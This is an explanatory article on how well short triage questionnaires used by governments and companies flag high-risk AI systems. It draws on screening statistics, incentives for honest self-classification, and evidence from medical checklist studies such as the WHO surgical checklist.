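# Do short triage checklists catch high-risk AI deployments?

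## What a triage checklist is and where AI governance uses one

A triage checklist is a short set of questions that an organisation asks about each proposed artificial intelligence (AI) system to decide which ones need a full risk review. Organisations use one so that low-risk systems can move on quickly. Officials in the Australian state of New South Wales expect their spreadsheet version to cut an assessment from days to less than 30 minutes, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*.

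Triage saves time by leaving most systems without a close review, so a few early answers matter a great deal. The Australian Government's *4. Threshold assessment outcome* sets out one such process for federal agencies. An assessing officer rates the risks of a proposed use. If every rating is low, the officer may recommend skipping the full assessment, and an approving officer reviews that recommendation and the analysis behind it. If even one risk is rated medium, the assessing officer must complete the full assessment, change the system's scope or function until the rating falls to low, or abandon the use.

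Suppose the officer rates a harmless system too high. The full assessment will probably reveal the mistake, at the cost of some staff time. If the officer rates a dangerous system too low and the approving officer agrees, the system goes into service as a cleared case, and normally nobody looks at it again. How much a screen protects people therefore depends on how many high-risk systems it flags, and after that on what the organisation does about them. (A high-risk system is one for which the rule in question demands extra safeguards; the legal label differs between jurisdictions.)

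### Two instruments with one name

The word "checklist" covers two instruments. An execution checklist is a short list that prompts people to carry out steps they already know. With the surgical safety checklist, for example, the operating team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and the site before the first incision. Every patient gets the same steps, and the list guards against forgetting a step. A triage screen is a short set of questions that sorts cases into those that need full review and those that may proceed, and its typical failure is a wrong answer.

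US federal policy contains both. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets the rules for agencies' own use of AI. Agencies first decide whether a use is "high-impact", which is triage. If it is, they must carry out seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a route of appeal and a channel for feedback. These practices work much like an execution checklist. An agency could carry out all seven for every use it labelled high-impact and still run a more dangerous use without any of them because it had labelled that use wrongly.

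Researchers have tested both kinds of instrument far more thoroughly in medicine than in AI governance, and some of the medical evidence carries over. Either kind works only if busy people read it carefully, answer honestly even when that makes more work for them, and act on the result. If surgical teams record steps as done without doing them, project managers filling in a form alone may well do the same.

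Results from medical checklists and questionnaires do not show how accurate an AI triage checklist is. An execution checklist does not classify anything, so a fall in surgical deaths after a hospital adopts one does not show what share of high-risk AI systems a questionnaire would flag. Medical screening questionnaires do have accuracy figures, but each figure applies to one set of questions, one condition and one group of patients. The figure for a depression questionnaire is therefore not even a rough estimate of the accuracy of an AI intake form.

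### The main screens

In the European Union, a system's provider determines whether the AI Act makes it high-risk. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* condenses this test into a six-step "quick classification checklist". US federal agencies determine whether AI is high-impact by asking whether its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. In an annual survey, California's state agencies report each system that assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection* explains the survey. Canadian departments complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which places a system on one of four impact levels but is hardly short, with 65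 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. Companies also use their own intake forms. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a process in which employees answer "a small set of fact-based questions" and software routes them to the requirements that apply.

### Anatomy of an intake screen

The person who fills in the form usually wants the system. Under this arrangement, called self-classification, the owner or developer answers the questions and so decides the risk class. The owner knows the system best but also bears the consequences of a "yes". Canada recommends a multi-disciplinary team. The State of Indiana's *AI Use Case Questionnaire* (2026) has the submitter name a privacy officer, a business owner, a technical lead, a security contact and whoever holds the budget, which at least leaves a record of who was responsible.

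Most organisations screen early. The Australian Government's seven *AI screening questions* are meant to be used before anyone writes a business case or commits money. The software company SAP puts every use case through an impact assessment at the start of development, according to the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023, updated May 2026). Problems found early are cheap to fix, but the answers at that stage describe only a plan. Canadian departments therefore complete their questionnaire twice, at the beginning of design and again before the system goes into production, to confirm that the answers match what the team built.

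The questions tend to cover the system's purpose, the people it affects, the kind of decision involved, and the part a human plays in that decision. Actual forms cover these less completely. On Indiana's form, submitters describe the intended use in free text, tick the domains concerned (including health, employment, law enforcement and public benefits), classify the sensitivity of the data and estimate the number of end users. That estimate leaves out people who are affected by the system but don't use it. If five caseworkers used a tool to rank thousands of people's benefit claims, the submitter would tick the smallest band, 1–10. The form also has no question that deals directly with whether a person checks the output before it takes effect.

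The human role in a decision can determine how a system is classified. California's high-risk class can include systems that only assist a human decision. In one of the state's worked examples, a state employee relies on a generative AI tool's scores to advance or reject job applicants, and the tool is high-risk. Federal agencies apply a slightly different test. Human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the high-impact class, but the AI output has to be a principal basis for the decision. The Office of Management and Budget accepts that AI can form part of a sensitive decision process without meeting that condition. Two hiring managers using identical software might therefore reach different answers if one describes the score as one input among several and the other calls it the main one.

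Organisations also differ in how they turn answers into a class. With the seven Australian questions, a "yes" to any one means that the use may need stricter controls, and there are no scores or automatic outcomes. An older explanation from SAP likewise treats any one of five criteria as enough:

- the system processes personal data
- it processes sensitive personal data
- it could harm people's well-being
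- it makes automated decisions
- it operates in a high-risk sector such as healthcare or human resources

Read literally, the first criterion alone would flag much ordinary business software. SAP can use such a broad criterion only because its ethics staff check each high-risk classification before a steering committee considers the case. The US memorandum instead lists 15 categories of use, from traffic control to parole decisions, that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless an official determines otherwise.

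Answering "yes" to a triage question leads to further review. In New South Wales, a public chatbot that collects sensitive personal information must go through privacy, cyber security, legal and accessibility checks, and then to an AI Review Committee. The Australian Government's *12. Use case review and next steps* requires federal agencies to put a use with a high inherent risk rating under a governance body. Microsoft sends a use to specialist review if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company counted more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, alongside nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. These counts measure the reviewers' workload, not how many sensitive uses the opening questions missed.

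US agencies must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply with the minimum practices, so they have a strong interest in whether a system gets that label. The Department of Energy moved two uses out of the high-impact class around the April 2026 compliance deadline, which freed them from the requirements, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

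A "no" usually triggers no further requirements, though some rules require a record of it. A US official who decides that a use in one of the 15 listed categories is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and that officer may reopen the decision at any time. This duty does not cover uses outside the list. Canadian departments publish their final results at every impact level. The European Commission proposed ending registration for Annex III systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports that the proposal failed, although *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) describes the remaining duty as relaxed. California's survey leaves less of a record. Even an agency with no high-risk systems must respond, but it makes separate entries only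 for systems it considers high-risk, so a system it wrongly ruled out would have no entry.

### How to measure a screen's accuracy

Take an organisation that screens 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are truly high-risk. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Truly high-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged for full review | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Cleared | 30 | 810 | 840 |
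| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk cases that the screen flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of cases that are not high-risk that the screen clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are truly high-risk, here 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly high-risk, here 70 of 160, or 44%. The screen misses 30 high-risk systems, and more than half of the systems it sends to reviewers (90 of 160) are false alarms, even though its specificity is 90%.

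Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the questions:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the numbers above, the positive predictive value is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.09), or about 44%. If an organisation used the same screen but only 20 in 1,000 of its systems were high-risk, the screen would catch 14, miss 6 and raise 98 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would drop to 12.5%. Reviewers would find seven false alarms for every real case and might reasonably start to distrust the form, although its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

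The overall share of correct answers is a poor substitute for these measures. It is 88% in the table, but a screen that cleared every system would score 90% and miss all 100 of the high-risk ones.

Testing whether a checklist catches high-risk systems requires a reference standard, the best available independent judgement of a case's true class. For an AI system, this might come from a panel of lawyers and engineers who study the full documentation without seeing the owner's answers. Their judgement holds only for the rule they are applying. For example, California asks departments to answer its survey even if they have already filed a form on a high-risk generative AI system, because the form and the survey define high risk differently.

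The reference standard also has to be applied to the cleared cases, but organisations don't ordinarily do this. An organisation that fully reviews only the systems its screen flags can fill in the top row of the table and calculate the 44%, but it cannot calculate the sensitivity because it has never counted the 30 missed systems. To estimate that number, it would have to fully review some cleared systems too. In the invented example, a random sample of 100 cleared systems would contain three or four high-risk ones on average, but it could easily contain one or six, which would put the estimate of missed systems anywhere from about 8 to about 50.

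## What theory says a short screen can and cannot do

A questionnaire prevents harm only if several other things go right as well. Somebody has to fill it in, reviewers have to get round to the systems it flags, and their review has to change something, such as the design, the safeguards or the decision to deploy at all. If every high-risk system would do the same amount of harm, the share of that harm prevented is a product of four factors:

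harm prevented = share of high-risk systems screened × sensitivity × share of flagged systems reviewed × share of reviews that change the outcome

Suppose an organisation has 100 high-risk systems (all the figures for organisations in this section are invented). Staff fill in the form for 80 of them, and the form flags 56. Reviewers get to about 34 of those, and half of the reviews lead to a real change. The process therefore changes about 17 of the 100 systems (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17). The other 83 go into service as their owners first proposed them, even though none of the four rates looks disastrous on its own.

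| Factor | Starting value | Harm prevented if it rises by 10 points | Harm prevented if it were perfect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share screened | 80% | 18.9% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 19.2% | 24% |
| Share of flagged systems reviewed | 60% | 19.6% | 28% |
| Share of reviews that change the outcome | 50% | 20.2% | 34% |

Because the factors multiply, a ten-point improvement helps most when made to the lowest factor. Here that is the last step, which is so weak that even a flawless questionnaire would leave 76 of the 100 systems unchanged. The table leaves out how hard each improvement would be, which could reverse the order. One new line in the purchasing rules might bring many more systems into the screen, while getting reviews to change systems might require giving reviewers the power to stop a launch. The table also treats all systems as equally dangerous. If the 20 unscreened systems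 include the most dangerous ones, coverage matters more than the table shows.

Wilson and Jungner (1968) addressed the same problem in public health. Their World Health Organization monograph, *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, listed ten principles for deciding whether to screen a population. Only two concern the test itself. Others require an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. Wilson and Jungner thought the ability to treat was perhaps the most important criterion. In at least one survey they cited, patients whose lung cancer was found early by X-ray lived little longer, if at all, than patients who had gone to a doctor with symptoms. The last factor in the product was close to zero, even though the X-rays found real cases.

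They also wanted screening to be a continuing process. Doctors who screened dockworkers around San Francisco in 1951 made new diagnoses in over 19% of them, and a second round ten years later still led to new diagnoses in 14%. An AI system can change much faster than a dockworker's health, so an answer given at the design stage may be out of date within months.

### How the questions combine

A screen's sensitivity depends partly on where its designer sets the cutoff. Wilson and Jungner illustrate this with a blood test for anaemia in 100 people, 20 of whom are anaemic. If doctors flag everyone below 12 grams of haemoglobin per 100 millilitres, they catch 19 of the 20 and raise 10 false alarms. If they lower the cutoff to 10 grams, they catch 15 and raise 2 false alarms.

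In a questionnaire, the rule for combining answers takes the place of this adjustable setting. For example, two questions might each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, with independent errors.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| One question alone | 60% | 90% |
| Flag if either answer is "yes" | 84% | 81% |
| Flag only if both answers are "yes" | 36% | 99% |

Under the either-yes rule, the screen misses a high-risk system only if both questions miss it, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. A harmless system must pass both questions, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Under the both-yes rule, the screen catches a high-risk system only if both questions flag it (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%), and it flags a harmless system only if both questions are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and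 colleagues, 2024) gives the medical nicknames for these rules, "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

The gap widens with more questions. If any "yes" flags a system, seven independent questions of this quality would catch over 99% of high-risk systems but clear only 48% of harmless ones. The Australian Government's seven screening questions use the same rule, but these percentages are not an estimate of their accuracy.

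It is generous to assume that the two questions' errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, and that real test results may well be correlated. On an intake form, the same person usually answers every question from the same understanding of the project. An owner who thinks of a hiring tool as "just a search function" will probably answer both the question about its purpose and the question about affected people incorrectly. If the correlation between the two questions' errors on high-risk systems were 0.5, the either-yes rule would catch 72% of those systems instead of 84%. A second question adds most when it catches what the first misses, so it may help to have somebody else answer it, such as the privacy officer.

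Exemptions work like the both-yes rule. The European Commission's *Article 6* contains the AI Act's test for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. A listed system is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, and a provider can rely on that exception if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
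- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, absent proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

A system is therefore classed as high-risk only if it gets a "yes" on the list and a "no" on all four exemptions. Suppose that providers correctly recognise 90% of truly high-risk systems as listed uses, and that they wrongly claim each exemption for 5% of those systems, independently. Sensitivity falls to 0.9 × 0.95⁴, or about 73%. This can happen even if every exemption is reasonable, because each one gives the provider another chance to misclassify a high-risk system as not high-risk.

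A correctly applied exemption is not a miss, because the law does not regard that system as high-risk. Exemptions are meant to improve specificity. Without them, a tool that only reformats job applications could face the same duties as one that ranks them. The Act also limits misses with an override, under which a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, still includes the four conditions and the override. The US test also requires two yes answers, since an AI output must be a principal basis for a decision and that decision must have significant effects.

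The either-yes rule can prevent less harm than a less sensitive screen, because its extra false alarms take up reviewers' time. Wilson and Jungner leaned towards sensitivity when screening for disease. They accepted a fairly high rate of false alarms but wanted very few missed cases, because a missed case can be a disaster for the person concerned. Suppose the organisation in the first example has 1,000 systems, of which 100 are high-risk, and screens 800, including 80 of the high-risk ones. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, the form flags 128 systems, and reviewers have time for 77. If the organisation switches to the either-yes pair, the form flags 204. The same 77 reviews, taken in no particular order, now reach 25 high-risk systems instead of 34, and the harm prevented drops from 17% to 13%. The organisation could avoid this by hiring more reviewers or by reviewing the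 most worrying systems first.

Some cases will be doubtful under any rule. Blood pressure varies continuously across a population, and Wilson and Jungner warned that the borderline group can be far larger than the group with disease. The influence of a score on a manager's decision also varies by degree. A form that accepts only "yes" or "no" hides this doubt, and the owner usually picks the answer they prefer. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a rule in which only people with an indeterminate first result take a second test. Similarly, an answer of "unsure" on an AI form could lead to a short conversation with a reviewer.

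### Finding the systems a screen missed

Most organisations could not replace the invented 70% with a measured figure, because they review only the systems they flag. Reviewing a few cleared systems as well helps, but the checklist will still look better than it is unless the estimate adjusts for the small share of cleared systems reviewed. Statisticians call this error verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a worked example. Doctors scan 500 people for cancer, and 100 have abnormal scans. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms 50 cancers. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among the people who have biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

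The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983, applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among the 100. One-eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies 50 among the 400. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

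Checking people who pass a screen can reveal how many cases it misses, as a trial of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test shows. After seven years, doctors recommended a biopsy to every man not yet diagnosed with cancer, whatever his PSA level. In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues found that a PSA cut-off of 4.1 nanograms per millilitre caught only 20.5% of the cancers. Biopsying only the men above the cut-off would have missed the rest. The men all started the trial with low PSA levels, so the figure does not apply to a first test in the general population.

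Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values are still unbiased if the decision to check a case depended only on the test result.

A random audit of cleared systems avoids the bias. In the previous section's table, 30 of the 840 cleared systems were truly high-risk, so an audit of 200 would find about 7 of them on average. Scaling up to all 840 gives about 29 missed systems. With the 70 that the screen caught, the estimated sensitivity is about 70%, which matches the true value. But an audit of this size could easily find 3 or 12 by chance, and the estimate would then be 85% or 58%. The audit also more than doubles the number of reviews, adding 200 to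 the 160 that the screen already requires.

A smaller audit costs less but can be badly misleading, especially when it finds nothing. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula, often called the rule of three, for surgeons who report no complications. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 3/n. For an audit that finds no high-risk systems among 60 cleared ones, that limit is 5%, because if 5% of cleared systems were high-risk, the chance of drawing 60 in a row that were not would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%.

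So an audit that finds no misses among 60 cleared systems is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%, or 42 of the 840. In the invented organisation, where the screen missed 30 systems, an audit of 60 would find none of them about one time in ten. Managers could then report no misses even though the screen had missed 30% of the systems it was supposed to catch. They would need 300 clean reviews to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

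The same fragility affects published medical figures. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a study that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer swab test. Only 122 of the 435 women had received the definitive examination. If the swab had missed one case among those 122, the estimate would have fallen to 70%.

Auditors have to sample cleared systems at random, or at least with known probabilities. If they pick the ones that have drawn complaints, they will probably find more problems per review, which is a good way to prevent harm, but they cannot extrapolate the result to the rest. They also need a complete record of cleared systems to sample from. In the EU, a provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk must document that assessment and register the system. A provider that wrongly decides its system is not on the list at all has no such duty, so a sample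 from the register would never include that mistake.

### Why an owner might answer "no"

So far the errors have been accidents. Under self-classification the owner also has a reason to prefer one answer, and the economics of law enforcement offers a simple way to think about it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the person could gain by spending the time and resources on something else. For an owner who knows that a system is high-risk, the honest answer costs a review. The dishonest answer costs nothing unless somebody finds out. The owner gains from declaring "high-risk" only if

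chance of being caught × penalty > cost of review

Suppose the review would cost the owner €50,000 in staff time and delay, and the organisation audits a random 60 of its 840 cleared systems each year. The owner's chance of selection is 1 in 14, so the penalty would have to exceed €700,000 to make a false answer more expensive than an honest one. With 200 audits, the chance rises to about 24% and the threshold falls to €210,000. If auditors recognised a wrongly cleared system only half the time, both thresholds would double. Random audits therefore deter false answers as well as measuring how well the screen works, provided owners know about them.

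Many organisations do not penalise a false answer and only tell the owner to complete the review. In this model, owners then never have an incentive to answer honestly, because they would choose a possible review later over a certain review now.

Under *Article 80* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), a provider faces fines if an authority establishes that it misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk requirements. Authorities may use the EU's database of registered systems to decide what to check, according to the text on activeMind.legal. But they have to establish why the provider misclassified the system, which may be hard when the exemptions depend on phrases like "narrow procedural task". Any such difficulty lowers the chance that a provider who misclassifies on purpose is caught and fined.

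Raising the penalty seems cheaper than adding audits, which need staff. But Becker showed that a larger penalty and a higher chance of being caught are interchangeable only for people who are indifferent to risk. People who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of being caught, and people who dislike it respond more to the size of the penalty. Becker also raised the possibility that judges and juries would be unwilling to convict, and a manager may be just as reluctant to end a colleague's career over a form.

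If false answers are common, they reduce sensitivity. Suppose the owners of one in five high-risk systems shape their answers to pass the screen, and all succeed. A screen that catches 70% of high-risk systems when owners answer honestly would then catch 56%, and the harm prevented in the opening example would drop from 17% to 13%. Testing the form with neutral volunteers would not reveal this loss.

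Among other things, the model leaves out honest mistakes. An owner who misreads a question is not choosing to give a false answer, and raising the fine will not make the question clearer. A larger fine might also lead nervous owners to declare harmless systems high-risk, which would fill the reviewers' queue.

Professional norms would also lead many engineers and officials to answer truthfully even if lying carried no penalty. Becker allowed for this by including a person's willingness to break the law among the influences on the number of offences. If the public learns of a false answer, the damage to reputation can be a much larger penalty than any fine, but this does little to deter false answers about an internal tool that no outsider has heard of. The person who fills in the form may also bear neither the burden of the review nor the penalty for a false answer. A junior project manager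 whose launch is next week is likely to think more about meeting that date.

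## The before-and-after studies that made checklists famous

Between 2006 and 2010, three groups of medical researchers reported that checklists had greatly reduced infections, complications or deaths in hospitals. All three groups tested execution checklists, not triage screens. Their studies are still useful here because they suggest that a short form can change outcomes and show how much else the hospitals changed when they introduced one. All three studies compared hospitals before and after these changes, a method that can easily overstate an effect.

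### The WHO surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization (WHO) in eight hospitals, from Toronto and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team goes through the list aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are checks, such as whether the patient has a known allergy. Others have the team share information, such as each person's name and role and how much blood loss the surgeon expects.

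Each hospital picked one to four operating rooms for the study. Researchers first collected data on 3,733 consecutive patients aged 16 or over who had non-cardiac surgery in those rooms. The hospitals then introduced the checklist over a period of one week to one month, and the researchers collected the same data on another 3,955 patients. They followed each patient until discharge or for 30 days, whichever came first. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from just under 60 deaths to just over 30. The share of patients with a major complication, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

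The hospitals received much more than a checklist. A local investigator led the project at each hospital, and management had to support the work. Before the checklist was introduced, the central team told each investigator where the hospital's care had fallen short during the first period. Staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the central team sent a training video and visited every site. Three hospitals also started giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were frequent. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%.

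Results from individual hospitals make it hard to tell how the programme worked. At one hospital in a poorer country, wound infections dropped from 20.5% to 3.6% while correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, which could plausibly explain the drop. At one in a rich country, staff were already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients. That figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings might explain this fall, or it might have had a cause unrelated to the checklist. The researchers could not measure how often teams held the briefings.

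The hospital with the large drop in infections also accounts for a fair part of the overall result. Without it, the site figures imply that complications fell from about 10% to 7%, a reduction of 30% instead of 36%. Haynes and colleagues found that the result remained statistically significant whichever hospital they left out.

### Catheter infections in Michigan

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, which are tubes that end in or near the heart. The programme involved 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, and promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin as an insertion site, and removing catheters that patients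 no longer needed.

The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months and was still zero at 18 months. (A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.) The mean rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 by 16 to 18 months.

A median of zero means that at least half of the units recorded no infections in a given three-month period. It does not show that infections had almost disappeared, because many units were small and could record none by chance. A unit with 500 catheter-days in three months and a true rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days would average 0.7 infections per period and have about a 50% chance of recording none. The fall in the mean is more informative, although the first and last figures don't cover exactly the same units. A statistical model that adjusted for hospital size and teaching status estimated a 66% reduction.

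The checklist was a small part of what these units introduced. The programme also included:

- a physician and a nurse in each unit as team leaders, with coaching, conference calls every other week and statewide meetings twice a year
- a cart with all the supplies for inserting a catheter
- a practice of stopping colleagues who skipped a step, except in an emergency
- a discussion on daily rounds of which catheters could come out
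- regular feedback to each team on its infections
- a daily goals sheet, a general programme on safety culture and a separate effort to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators

The researchers also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives and asked them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the letter, 64% kept it in their catheter carts.

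Pronovost and colleagues could not work out how much each part contributed, and they lacked the resources to observe whether clinicians followed the steps. A hospital that copies only the checklist therefore cannot use their results to predict its own. A company that copies another company's AI intake form, without the reviewers and the authority behind it, has much the same problem.

### The Dutch SURPASS checklists

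More than half of surgical errors happen outside the operating room, so a Dutch group designed a checklist for the patient's whole hospital stay. *Development and validation of the SURgical PAtient Safety System (SURPASS) checklist* (De Vries, Hollmann and Smorenburg, 2009) drew on observations of more than 170 high-risk operations. SURPASS is a series of short checklists that different people sign, including the ward doctor, surgeon, anaesthetist and ward nurse. The nurse also confirms that the doctor has completed the doctor's list, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *SURPASS* (2010).

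The group published its results from six hospitals in 2010. Jenkins (2011) explains in *Effects of a Safety Checklist on Surgical Patient Outcomes* that the hospitals took nine months to introduce the lists in all their departments and collected data for three months before and three months after. Each three-month period included roughly 3,800 patients. Complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Five similar hospitals that did not use SURPASS collected the same data over the same period, and their results did not change significantly.

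In a sample of the checklists, staff had completed a median of 80% of the items. Complications were about 40% less common among patients whose checklists were more complete than the median. The extra checks may have prevented complications, but it may also be easier to complete every item for a straightforward patient, who was less likely to have a complication anyway.

### How a before-and-after study can overstate an effect

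A simple before-and-after study attributes the whole change in outcomes to the programme, though part of it may have other causes. The three studies account for those causes to varying degrees.

Outcomes may already have been improving. Hospitals often adopt a safety programme when a problem is attracting attention everywhere, so they are probably taking other steps against it too. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a "rising tide". One of their examples is a quality programme for HIV clinics. In participating clinics, the share of patients whose virus was under control rose from 41% to 52%, so a before-and-after study would have put the programme's effect at 11 points. But the share also rose in the comparison clinics, from 44% to 50%. The remaining difference of 5 points could plausibly be due to chance.

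Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year because an existing trend is unlikely to reduce complications by a third so quickly. This is reasonable, but they had no comparison hospitals to test it. The Michigan study lasted longer, so any existing trend had more time to affect the results. Infection rates there kept falling for 18 months, which could mean that the programme grew more effective or that infections were falling anyway. Pronovost and colleagues noted that nobody had observed similar falls outside Michigan, but they had no data from the state's other units.

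SURPASS is best protected against this problem because it had comparison hospitals, although some other change could have affected only the six hospitals with the checklist. Chen and colleagues point out that comparisons can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a useful programme may appear to have no effect if the comparison hospitals adopt similar practices on their own.

A second problem is regression to the mean, which can mislead when hospitals introduce checklists after an unusually bad period. Suppose a unit that averages 10 infections a year has 15 one year by chance, and its manager responds by introducing a checklist. The next year the unit will probably have about 10 again, and the checklist will seem to have prevented a third of the infections even if it had no effect.

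Regression to the mean probably does not explain the WHO results, because the researchers chose hospitals for their geographic spread. Michigan's units chose when to start, so some may have started after a few bad months. But regression to the mean should produce a single drop followed by a steady rate, and Michigan's rate kept falling. The participating units also had 85% of the state's intensive care beds, too many for them all to have joined after a few bad months. In the Dutch hospitals that used the checklist, complication rates were stable during the three months before they introduced it.

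Relying on volunteers may also bias the results, because a hospital that is keen to try a checklist will probably use it more carefully than others would, and may fix other problems at the same time. Every team in the Michigan project wanted the programme, which is one reason the researchers could not assign it at random. So much of the state took part that the programme's success was not confined to a few enthusiasts. Still, none of the three studies shows what happens when managers impose a checklist on reluctant staff.

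People may also work more carefully because they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). In the WHO study, the fall in complications remained significant after the researchers adjusted for whether an observer was in the room. The adjustment does not account for teams that behaved differently because their hospital was part of a famous project. The Dutch hospitals presented SURPASS to staff as a way to improve care, without mentioning the research.

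Hospitals can also change how they count. The Michigan figures normally included a catheter infection only if someone had sent blood to a laboratory, so a unit that sent fewer samples would have reported fewer infections without making anyone safer. Three units changed their definition of an infection to match the national one, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline data, mostly because they started the programme immediately.

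Pronovost and colleagues had fairly good answers to these concerns. Hospital infection-control staff, who were independent of the units, counted the infections. In the 53 units with continuous data, the estimated reduction at the end was even larger, at 85%. Recording was a bigger problem when England later copied the programme. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that in 16 of the 17 participating units it covers, staff said they had introduced a system for collecting infection data because of the programme.

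Data collectors in the WHO study must have known which patients had surgery after the checklist arrived. This could have influenced their judgement of borderline complications, but is much less likely to have affected the count of deaths. The Dutch study used a national register that was already more than ten years old. With AI, a change in recording could easily hide a benefit. If an organisation introduced an intake form and an incident-reporting system in the same month, its recorded incidents would probably rise even if the form had prevented some.

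None of these safeguards corrects for the fact that successful studies are more likely to be published. If 200 hospitals tested a useless checklist, about five would see a statistically significant improvement by chance, and those five would be the most likely to publish. Complications fell too much in the WHO study for luck alone to be a good explanation. But selection also exaggerates real effects, because the most impressive results get the most attention.

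Other researchers' results give some reason to suspect this. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues noted that only programmes with team training or several checklists had shown benefits as large as the WHO's. Their own study found no significant fall in deaths.

### How quickly policy followed

The WHO launched its checklist in June 2008, about three months before the researchers finished collecting data, according to NHS England's *Decade of improved outcomes for patients thanks to Surgical Safety Checklist* (2019). When the results appeared online on 14 January 2009, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national programmes to introduce it. The Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one-third* (2009) also reported a "sprint" to bring the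 checklist to 4,000 American hospitals. Donald Berwick, who headed the institute behind that effort, called the checklist "ready right now for adoption by every hospital that performs surgery".

*Right patient?* (Laurance, 2009) reported that the order to surgeons in England and Wales came the next day. Lord Darzi, then a health minister, was also a surgeon at the London hospital in the study and had chaired the WHO group that devised the list. His involvement probably helps explain the speed. It also meant the government was acting on evidence that one of its own ministers had helped produce.

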